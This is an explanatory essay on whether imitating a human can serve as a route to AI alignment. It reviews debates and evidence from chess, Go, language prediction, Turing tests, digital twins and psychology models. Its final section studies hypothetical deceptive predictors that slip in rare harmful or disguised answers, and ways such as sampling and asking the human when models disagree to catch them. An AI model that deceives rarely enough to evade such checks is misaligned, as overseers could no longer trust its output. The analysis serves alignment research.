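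A question alone doesn't determine H's answer, which also depends heavily on H's state of mind. In the prime example, a reader of the text lacks H's private memory of the two primes. A detailed enough recording would show that H had thought of 83 and 97, and predicting "8051" would then take only a multiplication.

An up-to-date recording would make the task too easy. The learner could detect that H had already chosen an action and would learn nothing about how H chooses, so Wyeth would use older recordings as training went on. But an older recording leaves more of H's behaviour undetermined, because H has had time to notice new things and to change course for reasons the recording doesn't show. Prediction then again becomes harder than sampling. The plan works only if the learner has found something like a simulation of H by this stage and keeps using it.

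Wyeth admitted that he had no theory to show that a neural network imitating a person would generalise to new situations, and he called generalisation the main bottleneck. The problem is harder than usual here because the person being imitated keeps learning. Wyeth hoped that new mathematics would help, and thought developers could make several attempts as long as the system's abilities didn't extend much further than its alignment. One commenter was sceptical because generalisation has long been a notorious problem in machine learning, but Wyeth replied that it was rapidly improving in practice. Another commenter pointed out that H's brain state changes with the situation and can't ordinarily be observed, so it is unclear how much extra data a learner would need.

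Wyeth considered the outside world the biggest obstacle. If H phones a supplier during the review, the learner may have to predict what the supplier says as well as what H does, and the recordings don't include the supplier's brain.

Wyeth also expected the method to carry a significant "alignment tax", which is the ability developers give up in exchange for safety. Training from scratch means giving up everything existing models have already learned. He guessed that brains are so inefficient that the gap between an imitated person and the best AI would grow rather than stay at a fixed ratio. In return, he wrote in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, developers could run a faithful simulation of a person faster as computers improved, and use it as an alignment researcher they had good reason to trust. They would still have to find out how it could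 safely improve itself.

Amplification as Christiano described it uses only questions and answers, so the developers would have to collect much more data to try this. But they would need the brain recordings only for H. From A1 onwards, much of the system they want to copy consists of models, and they can record exactly what happens inside those.

### Imitating someone who is learning

In March 2026, Byrnes explained more fully why he doubted that a model could imitate a person's learning over weeks and months. He used the example of a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. It starts by playing at random and improves over a million steps by permanently changing the numbers, or weights, in its network. Developers train a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, on the whole record to predict the program's next move. They then freeze the transformer's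 weights and let it play.

Byrnes expected the transformer to play about as well as the program had by the end of the record, but not to keep improving as the program would. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the program's weights using only its own temporary activity. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and eventually find the right learning algorithm. But Byrnes thought the only practical way for a real system to find out the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out. Developers who did this would be running a learning algorithm, so they would no longer be doing imitation learning.

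Byrnes also proposed an experiment. Developers would remove everything related to linear algebra from a language model's training data, then give the trained model textbooks on the subject without updating its weights. He predicted that it couldn't answer difficult questions that went beyond the books, because the ideas depend on one another and the model would have to make sense of them again each time it produced a token. A person could learn the subject from the same books in weeks or months, because her brain would change as she read.

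Some readers blamed the architecture rather than imitation. One noted that a transformer can take only a limited number of learning steps in a row for each token it produces, however developers train it. Another thought a transformer could get around this by writing itself explanations and reading them back. Byrnes answered that notes help only someone who can understand them. If the student sent her finished notes back in time to herself before she knew any linear algebra, she would still need weeks to learn it. Nobody had run his experiment, and his opponent thought larger models with more reinforcement learning might learn to write useful notes.

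Wyeth replied that a system could learn by imitation to run a learning algorithm. The developers would need to start with a very good learning algorithm. Training would then adjust it until it learned as the person does, including any changes to its own weights. He saw no reason in principle why this couldn't be practical. He admitted that a mental model much like Byrnes's had made his predictions about AI worse, and that he now leaned slightly towards betting that small changes to current methods would be enough.

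Byrnes agreed that the approach could work in principle once he understood that the developers would start with a family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that matched the person. But he asked why anyone with such a copy would need a more complicated plan when they could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed. Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, since nobody has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. He expected many copies working for shorter periods to be powerful, but much less capable than other systems that were easier to build.

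### When the person works for only a day

In amplification H never has weeks or months. Byrnes thought future language models might be able to reproduce what a group of brilliant people could do in one minute, because people can't learn much in so little time. He made a similar point about programming tasks that take a person eight hours. He thought somebody who had read two billion lines of code could do these tasks by combining things they already knew. If he is right, a copy with enough knowledge could do most of a day's work without learning the way H does.

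His objection would still apply when H has to master something unfamiliar during the shift. A copy that can't do this would start to fall behind H after the first few hours. The developers could shorten the shift to an hour, but then H would have less time to understand each question, and the system would depend even more on how H splits up questions.

Byrnes's remark about notes may be a bigger problem for amplification than his doubts about the copies. If a new idea takes a month to understand, no H ever understands it, even if every copy is perfect, because each H starts the day with what H knew at the beginning and can only read what others have written. Training between rounds does change the models' weights, so A5 might pick up ideas that no H could learn in a day. Byrnes didn't expect language models to develop useful new concepts by training on their own output in this way. When a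 reader mentioned a recent system that seemed to do something similar in mathematics, he replied that it relied on a program to check its proofs, and otherwise left the question open. In amplification, H does the checking and would have one day to decide whether A5's new idea was any good.

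## Do machines surpass people before they can imitate them?

If imitating people is harder than outdoing them, as Yudkowsky's objection implies, machines should surpass people in a field before they can imitate them well there. Researchers have measured both skill and imitation in board games, and imitation in writing, conversation, surveys and psychology experiments.

The answer depends on how good the imitation has to be. Nobody has shown that a machine imitates anyone exactly in any of these fields, so by that standard, wherever machines have surpassed people, they did so before they could imitate them. But Christiano needs only rough imitation, which machines have sometimes achieved before surpassing people.

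### Chess and Go

In chess, superhuman skill preceded imitation by more than twenty years. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict what ordinary players will do. Maia is based on AlphaZero's design but omits the search for good moves, and each of its networks was trained on games between players of a particular strength. The networks predicted between 46% and 52% of moves. Stockfish and Leela, two programs far stronger than any human, never predicted more than 46%, because they look for the best move and people often play another one.

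Progress since then has been modest. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared models on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, an online chess site. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and moves that people rushed at the end.

| Model | Year | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's strength) | 2020 | 51.6% |
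| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 2022 | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2025 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

Even a perfect predictor would score below 100% on this test because, as *Maia-2* (2024) notes, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Suppose that in some position H plays one move 57% of the time, a second 30% and a third 13%. Nobody can predict H's move more than 57% of the time. An exact imitator, choosing moves with the same probabilities, would agree with H only 43% of the time. A program that always played H's favourite move would score 57% but be a worse copy. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticises move accuracy for missing the natural variability of human decisions. Maia-3's score of 57.1% therefore shows that it predicts better than earlier models, but not how far it is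 from exact imitation.

Some of the earlier models' errors came from missing information. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, started with a model that saw only the board and the players' ratings. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2% on a different set of games. Otter is a tiny network by current standards, and training it took a month on a single graphics card. It became a better imitator by learning more about the player's situation, without needing to be better at chess than the player.

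A model without chess skill predicts very strong players less accurately. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely and gave a second model Stockfish's evaluation of each. For blitz players rated above 3000, who are among the best in the world, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 ranked first was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided.

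This supports Yudkowsky's claim that an imitator needs the abilities of the person it copies, but it doesn't show that the imitator needs greater ones. Stockfish is much stronger than these players, but a program that calculated only as well as they do might have helped as much. The experiment also leaves open whether Stockfish would help predict weaker players, because Carlson supplied its evaluations mostly for players rated above 2800.

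In Go, machines could roughly imitate experts before they could surpass them. In December 2014, Maddison, Huang and colleagues reported in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network trained on professional games predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, which matched the accuracy of a human player of 6 dan, a high rank. No program could yet beat the best professionals. DeepMind then built AlphaGo around a similar network, which predicted 57% of expert moves. The developers improved the network by having it play against itself, and they added a search. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

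Yudkowsky had in mind an imitation of Shusaku that would fool a scholar, and a network that is wrong 45% of the time falls short of that. Imitating a broader range of players also took longer. The network listed on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page for predicting players of all ranks and historical periods dates from July 2024, eight years after Lee's defeat.

The dates also reflect what people were trying to build. Chess programmers in the 1990s wanted to win, and could do that by searching through enormous numbers of moves. They didn't have AlphaZero's design or the millions of online games that Maia learned from. The long gap in chess is only weak evidence that imitation is harder, because few people were working on imitation for most of that time.

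### From an average player to a particular one

Maia imitates a typical player of a given strength. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, tried to imitate particular people by continuing Maia's training on one person's games at a time. They did this for 400 players and compared each personal model with the ordinary Maia network closest to the player's strength. The result depended heavily on how many games the person had played:

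| Games by the player | Ordinary Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Training on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance features of those games. With enough games, the personal models did 4 to 5 points better on average. The researchers did not get the same improvement for grandmasters.

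A difference of a few points is enough to identify someone. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players and checked which player's personal model best predicted the moves. This picked out the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. Accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%, when they used only the player's serious mistakes. With only ten games, and without the first 30 half-moves of each, the method identified the right player 11% of the time.

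That last result bears on Yudkowsky's point that an imitator has to reproduce weak moves as well as strong ones. These players' mistakes were regular enough for a fairly small network to learn without a superhuman grasp of psychology. But a model could identify a player after learning a few habits, without copying the player closely. McIlroy-Young and colleagues calculated that if the right model predicts 55% of moves and the wrong ones 50%, 20,000 moves are enough to find the right one at least 90% of the time.

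The amount of data matters for amplification because H can't produce many examples. An earlier method used 5,000 games from each player, which take about 1,000 hours to play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games. They first trained Maia-2 on a varied group of people who had each played many games. For a new player, they found the most similar member of this group and adjusted the model from there. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the earlier method had achieved. Developers could perhaps do the same for H by first collecting answers from many other people.

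When Carlson gave Matilda a description of each player's style, accuracy for the best blitz players rose by only another 0.2 points. Strong players often agree on the best move, which leaves less room for personal habits. H's answers may likewise be least personal when a question has a clear right answer.

### Guessing the next word

Language models were already better than people at predicting text while still worse at most things people do with text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from the web and guess each next token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every participant. Seven people practised for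 about five hours each and did no better than the others.

The comparison was a little unfair to the participants, who weren't used to tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests another explanation for the gap, that language models store more general knowledge than people do. For example, a person can't guess the name of a town they have never heard of.

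Log loss depends on the probability given to the real next token, not just on which token is guessed as likeliest, so a second experiment asked people for probabilities. In it, 54 people saw two possible next tokens, one real and one from a language model, and chose how likely each was. From these answers the researchers estimated the log loss people would have if they could assign a probability to every token. It was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019. The estimate is rough, because participants could choose only 11 odds, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often bad at stating probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues considered it reasonable evidence that people are poor at this task, but not a precise measure of human ability.

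These results confirm Yudkowsky's 2023 claim that being human isn't enough to do a GPT's task well. They also count against a natural extension of his argument, because GPT-2 predicted human text better than people could, yet it wrote far less coherently than they did and nobody would have called it a superintelligence. A machine can be superhuman at predicting people and still be far from perfect at it, because people are far from perfect at it too.

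Beating people at a task can even make a model a worse imitation of them. Psychologists measure human prediction by asking people to complete a sentence and counting how many choose each word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that large language models differ meaningfully from people in the words they favour. Something similar happens with reading speed. People slow down at surprising words, so a good model of a reader should find the same words surprising. But larger models, which predict the text itself better, predict reading times worse, according to research that *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reviews. (The paper's own result is that a language model can explain one kind of slowdown, which occurs when a sentence misleads the reader about its structure.)

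What counts as good imitation depends on the training data. Web text shows what people wrote, so training on it does not reward a model for sharing a reader's wrong guesses about the text. Amplification trains the model on H's own answers, so if H tends to overlook something, training rewards the model for overlooking it too.

### Passing for a person

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the results of a three-party Turing test with a judge, a person and a model. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5, when told to play a particular kind of character, passed for human in 73% of games. In earlier work by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4's best result was 49.7%, while real people convinced the judge 66% of the time.

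The successes are limited evidence because, as *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) points out, the researchers ran the tests in English, used participants in the United States, and gave the models elaborate instructions. The paper describes a new test in Finland, where people use AI a lot and models have had less Finnish than English text to learn from. A language model passed there too, but some attempts elsewhere have failed.

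If GPT-4.5 had behaved just like the people in the test, judges would have chosen it as the human half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so it differed noticeably from real people, and the judges misread the difference.

The test is also much easier than exact imitation because the model can choose what kind of person to be. The judge has never met that person, so can't tell whether the model has their opinions right. And the conversation is short. In ten-minute chats between people, Wellyanto and colleagues found that each participant wrote around 20 messages of about seven words. Suppose an imitation differs from H by a KL divergence of 0.002 per word. After 160 words, the evidence available to even an ideal judge would typically favor the writer not being H by only about 1.4 to 1. After 5,000 words, which H might write in a day or two, it would be about 22,000 to 1. A real judge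 would need more text, but an imitation that passes a short test could still fail a longer one.

### Friends and strangers

The test is harder for a machine to pass when the judges know the person it imitates. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several imitations with a small language model. They asked 60 questions, such as whether the volunteer preferred big cities or smaller ones, and mixed the volunteer's real answers with the imitations' answers. Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer rated one imitation's answers as more plausible than the real ones. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years chose the real answers most often.

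The researchers also found that training the model on the messages gave it the volunteer's casual style, while letting it look up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best. The study used one volunteer, twelve judges and a model with 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 could do. But the strangers and the friends judged imitations of the same person, and the imitations were good enough only for the strangers.

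Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, had got better results against judges who knew the person. They trained a small model on someone's messages and gave it a system for retrieving memories. The judges took it for a human in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best imitation that used only written instructions.

Wellyanto and colleagues then compared a machine with human impersonators. In their game, a judge chats with a friend and with somebody pretending to be that friend. The three discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and can't ask personal questions. When all the players were human, judges identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, close to the 15 expected by chance.

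The researchers next had Gemini 1.5 Pro impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave it his personality test results, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography, and relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages. His friends chose the machine over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds. When the machine competed against the author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Both results could easily be due to chance.

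A pass is weak evidence that the machine imitated the author well, because the human rounds showed that a person's friend can often impersonate them for ten minutes too. The comments afterwards are more informative. Some friends noticed that the machine overused the author's favourite emojis and phrases. One had called it incompetent and was surprised when it didn't argue, because the author would have. The instructions told the machine to stay on topic, which may partly explain these faults. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also already old when the paper appeared in November 2026.

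### Simulated survey respondents

A "digital twin" is a model that tries to answer new questions as a particular person would. The best-known examples come from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the method. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers gave each transcript to a language model and compared its survey answers with the person's. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 69%, its adjusted score is 86%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the models' adjusted score was also 86% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

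*Twin-2K-500* (2025) produced a similar figure from written answers. Its researchers asked just over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each and used the answers to build twins. The twins predicted answers to other questions with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for, such as the influence of a question's wording.

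These scores make the twins look more personal than they are. If 75% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about anyone. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore compared twins from the Twin-2K-500 data with simpler models:

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's full set of answers | 74.8% |
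| Only facts such as age and sex | 74.6% |
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Hundreds of answers about somebody's personality, reasoning and economic choices added almost nothing to a basic description. The researchers also tested how well the twins predicted who would score higher or lower than other people. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twin and person was only 0.20, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

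These twins imitated a population fairly well and individuals poorly. This may be partly because the researchers put the answers into the model's instructions, whereas McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained their chess models on thousands of decisions by each person. The twins also had to answer unfamiliar kinds of question. Developers of an imitator of H could partly avoid both problems by collecting H's answers to the kinds of question it will face.

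### Predicting choices and making them

Psychology experiments offer a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what each participant saw. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) aimed to build a single model that could predict human behaviour in many different experiments. They trained a large language model, Llama 3.1, on people's choices in 160 experiments on subjects such as gambling and memory (*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, 2026). The resulting model matched people's behaviour better than both the original model and established psychological models, including on some tasks it hadn't trained on.

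Much smaller models can predict people's behaviour in experiments nearly as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares Centaur with models trained in a similar way. One with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur's log loss of 0.42 on a task about choosing between risky options, and had a lower loss on a task that requires planning two steps ahead (0.26 against 0.46). It did slightly worse on several others. Predicting people in simple experiments evidently doesn't require a very capable model, though these losses don't show how much better a perfect predictor would do.

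Centaur showed a more serious weakness when it had to make the choices itself. Researchers test prediction by showing a model everything a participant has done so far and asking for the next choice, and they test imitation by letting the model make every choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a task in which people explore unfamiliar options when they have several choices left and take the best option they know when they have only one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it didn't show this change in behaviour when it played by itself. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, it also kept following outdated rules more than people do.

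When someone has just started exploring, their last few choices show it, so a predictor can follow along without knowing when to start exploring itself. An imitator of H has no such record to follow when it answers, so a low log loss on H's records would not be enough to show that it can do H's job. Other critiques, including *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), raise the separate objection that matching human choices doesn't show that a model thinks like a human.

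### Mathematics and software

In 2022, language models already predicted web text better than people did, but Shlegeris and colleagues cited a set of mathematics problems on which some people still outperformed the models. They also wrote that most people considered the models' programming below human level. By late 2026, AI had found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. In November, a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, describes the proof. Jarred Sumner wrote in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents supervised by one engineer had translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days.

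The order therefore differs from field to field:

| Field | Machines surpass people | Rough imitation of people in general | Imitation of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | 2020 | Clear gains from 2020, but not for grandmasters |
| Go | 2016 | 2014 | No comparable test |
| Mathematics and software | By 2026, on some major tasks | By 2022, for predicting web text | No comparable test |
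| Conversation | No agreed measure | 2025, in short tests | Often fails with friends in 2025 and 2026 |

The mathematics and software row compares somewhat different things, because most web text is about other subjects. Still, language models learned to predict human writing before they could outdo mathematicians, and developers built the later systems on that ability. AlphaGo's developers had likewise started by training a network to predict human moves. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong if he meant that machines must reach superhuman skill before they can imitate people even roughly.

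But this order helps Christiano only to a limited extent. Developers used imitation as a starting point and then trained for results, rather than carefully combining rough imitators under human supervision. With this training, AlphaGo soon surpassed the people it had copied. Less careful projects can also build on an early imitator, just as careful ones can.

Amplification needs imitations of the answers H gives after thinking for an hour or a day, and none of these tests measures quite that. A blitz player decides in seconds, a survey respondent ticks a box, and a chat lasts ten minutes. H's considered answers might be easier to imitate than a casual chat because they depend more on the subject and less on mood, or harder because they contain more reasoning. Researchers could find out by having several experts write long answers to the same questions and asking the experts' close colleagues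 to tell these from imitations.

They would need to test whether a model matches H's individual traits as well as H's competence. A model that answers as a typical engineer might notice the missing backup generator as reliably as H. But the developers chose H for honesty and good judgment, and the studies of digital twins suggest that a model can get most answers right while learning very little about how a person differs from others.

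## How much error in the imitation can alignment survive?

Yudkowsky used D for the imperfection of an imitation and asked how large D could be before the copy stopped being trustworthy. The answer depends on how D is measured, because two copies can be equally far from the human by one measure and differ enormously in the harm they might do. The accuracy figures for chess models and digital twins have the same limitation. If a model matches a person 75% of the time, that figure doesn't show what the model does in the other 25%.

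### Four ways to measure the error

Yudkowsky considered three measures of error in the imitation. One was the distance between outputs, treating each output as a list of numbers. He expected a guarantee based on this distance to fail "pretty damn fast" if something clever was choosing where the outputs differed.

Suppose H writes a building specification with 1,000 dimensions in millimetres. One copy gets every dimension wrong by half a millimetre, so its Euclidean distance from the original is 15.8. Another copy changes a single bolt from 12 mm to 8 mm, so its distance is 4. If the design tolerates errors of up to a millimetre, the first copy is harmless, but the second might bring down the building even though it is much closer to what H wrote.

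He was far happier with the copy of Christiano that would be five IQ points less intelligent but otherwise the same. If the developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, he thought they would be fairly well protected against hidden transmitters. A duller Christiano might miss a fault in a design but would be no more inclined to hide one. But nobody knows how to train a model to differ from a person in only this way. Developers could test how much duller the copy was, but the test wouldn't show whether anything else had changed.

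He had the least trust in measuring the error by whether a human can tell the copy from a person. That measure gives no protection against harms a human can't detect, and he thought that for a very capable system such harms covered "an enormous amount of lethal territory".

Training usually minimises a fourth quantity, average log loss. An imitator might match H perfectly except that one answer in a million is something harmful that H would never write. It would then give each of H's real answers a probability one part in a million lower, so its average loss would rise by only 0.000001 per answer. The developers could not notice such a small difference in a score that also reflects H's own unpredictability.

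If a model's average log loss is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can give at most about 1% probability to answers H would never write. But the limit is the same whether those answers contain spelling mistakes or sabotage.

| What the developers know | What this rules out | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are close together | Large changes to an output | A small change in a critical place |
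| The copy is the same person, slightly less clever | Deliberate harm the person would not do | Honest mistakes |
| A human can't tell the difference | Harm a human would notice | Harm a human would miss |
| The average log loss is nearly as low as possible | Frequent departures from what the person does | Rare departures, however harmful |

### Deception and ordinary imperfection

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Yudkowsky should distinguish harmful plans disguised as harmless ones from undetectable imperfections in general. If Christiano is not the sort of person who would disguise a harmful plan, a copy that did so would have to differ grossly from him, so a very accurate copy would not have that flaw, though it would still have others. The commenter was worried about disguised plans but not convinced that other undetectable flaws were much of a danger.

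This is reasonable if fidelity means having the same character. But a copy that deceives people once in a million answers is almost perfect by average log loss. The commenter's argument therefore needs the further assumption that a model that predicts Christiano's answers very accurately will share his honesty.

Cohen made a similar argument about values. Someone had objected that an imitator would have to represent human values accurately to be safe, whereas a reinforcement learner could be dangerous with only a rough idea of them. Cohen replied that small or moderate errors about a person's values were unlikely to end the world, because a model would have to be extremely wrong about a typical person to treat them as completely indifferent to human life.

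One commenter thought imitations could be quite imperfect as long as they accepted correction and avoided catastrophes. To test this idea, the commenter imagined people working as assistants to aliens, trying hard to help despite having very different brains and culture. At first the commenter doubted that the people could learn enough about alien life to avoid doing something terrible. The commenter later found the idea more feasible, because there seem to be few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and people could probably recognise them about as well as the aliens could. The assistants might still make a catastrophic mistake, but perhaps the risk wouldn't be much greater than if the aliens did the work themselves.

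The commenter thought imperfect copies could stay corrigible through many rounds of amplification if there is a "broad basin of corrigibility", meaning roughly that systems close to accepting correction tend to stay that way or improve. Without such a basin, distillation would probably destroy corrigibility.

### Yudkowsky's sample count

Yudkowsky asked how hard it would be to expose a predictor that was only rarely dishonest, and calculated that testing a million competing predictors would take millions of days of human work. He imagined a bureaucracy of people who each work for a day and together send a quadrillion messages. He supposed an attacker could corrupt its output by changing a billion of these messages, or one in a million.

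A dishonest predictor has to take the probability for its fake messages from the genuine ones. Whenever the developers check it against something a real person wrote, it will have given that message slightly less probability than an honest predictor did. Its odds relative to the honest predictor fall by a factor of 1 − 0.000001 each time:

- After one million samples, the factor is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 1/e = 0.37.
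- After seven million samples, it is about 1/e⁷, or roughly one in 1,100.

He then doubled the number of samples to allow for luck. A predictor can gamble by giving extra probability to some messages for no good reason. A fair gamble can improve its odds by a factor of 1,000, with a one-in-1,000 chance of success. Among a million predictors, about a thousand could succeed, and the developers would need another seven million samples to cancel out their gains. He suspected that the developers might need the full 14 million samples for each bad predictor.

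Each sample takes one person a day, so the hundred people Yudkowsky thought developers might be able to vet would need about 380 years to produce 14 million.

He also wasn't sure how the developers could find out where the predictors disagreed. A person could write so many different messages that no predictor could list a probability for each, and he couldn't see how to compare two predictors without such lists. He said he might be missing a mathematical trick.

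Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, however rare its fakes were, but he did not give a method. He called this a tricky mathematical problem, but not frightening compared with the others his approach faced. He thought the developers could probably extend the plan to imperfect imitations too, because problems of this sort tend to be either impossible or far easier than the rest of alignment. But he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, partly because he thought a million would be too few.

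Developers can use fewer samples by choosing questions on which an honest and a dishonest predictor would strongly disagree. If the honest predictor gives some answer a 99% probability and the dishonest one gives it 1%, seeing H write that answer once multiplies the odds in favor of the honest predictor by 99. But there may be no such questions for Yudkowsky's dishonest predictor, because its probabilities can always stay within a millionth of the honest one's.

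### Asking when the models disagree

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* doesn't need to expose this predictor. It sends each message with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and consults H the rest of the time. An honest model gives the fake messages no probability, so the imitator never sends one. The dishonest model gives the genuine messages a millionth less probability in total, so the imitator consults H about once in a million messages. It can do this indefinitely with the dishonest model still in its collection.

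The imitator would have to ask H more often if many models were dishonest. If a million of them each lowered the probability of a different genuine message by one millionth, the lowest probabilities could add up to zero, and the imitator would have to ask H every time.

Cohen and colleagues defined "plausible" with a number called α. The imitator gives every model a starting weight and updates it according to how well the model predicts H's own actions. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 5%. The imitator keeps the first three, since the third has about 9% of their combined weight, but drops the last, which has only 1% of the total.

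If the true model of H is in the collection and starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this chance is at most 0.1%. Some results also require that the world and H respond to an action in the same way whether H or the imitator took it.

Cohen and colleagues also put a limit on how often the imitator asks for help. If q is its probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

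expected sum of q³ over all time ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, q has to shrink towards zero. But the limit on the sum can be huge, as their own toy example shows. An employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. For each client, she includes each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 531,441 possible models of her. An imitator with an α of 10⁻¹⁴ has to find the right one, and the clients quit if it makes bad choices.

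In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on about 12,300 steps per run, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of the requests by itself. If every model starts with the same weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 10⁵⁰. The method can evidently work much better than the theorem guarantees, though here the true model was one of only half a million simple candidates.

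The imitator can still make H's unlikely actions more likely. In the earlier example with two models, H would ask about the schedule 30% of the time. The imitator also asks 30% of the time, but it hands the decision to H half the time, and H then asks in 30% of those cases, which brings the total to 45%. At each step, the probability of an action can rise by a factor of up to 1 + q, and these increases can build up over a long run.

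The limit Cohen and colleagues proved for bad events has to allow for this. While the true model remains in the collection, anything H would certainly never bring about stays impossible. The limit is much weaker for events that are unlikely but possible, because it falls only with roughly the cube of a logarithm. In a fairly easy case with two possible actions, 1,000 steps, an initial weight of one in 1,000 and an α of one in 100,000, the limit drops below 100% only for events whose probability under H is less than about e to the power of −360 million.

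Cohen and colleagues were not sure that their limits were the best possible. They also acknowledged that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the real person, so the collection may not contain the true model. They suggested, but didn't prove, that if the best available approximation of H makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator plausibly will too.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

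An imitator that misreads a diagram has to continue from a situation that H's records may not cover, much as ChatGPT had to continue its chess analysis after wrongly saying that a queen had been captured.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restated their result. If an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when acting on its own.

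The square appears because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make a mistake and more steps over which the mistake can continue. In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, an imitator that always recovers at once makes 0.1 mistakes on average. One that never recovers makes about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first average to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 19.

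Ross and colleagues proposed a correction called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developers train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations and then let it act. The expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the imitator got into. The developers add these answers to the data, train a new imitator on everything collected so far, and repeat. The imitator thus learns what the expert would do after the kinds of mistake that imitators actually make. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

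With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, in which case DAgger's advantage disappears.

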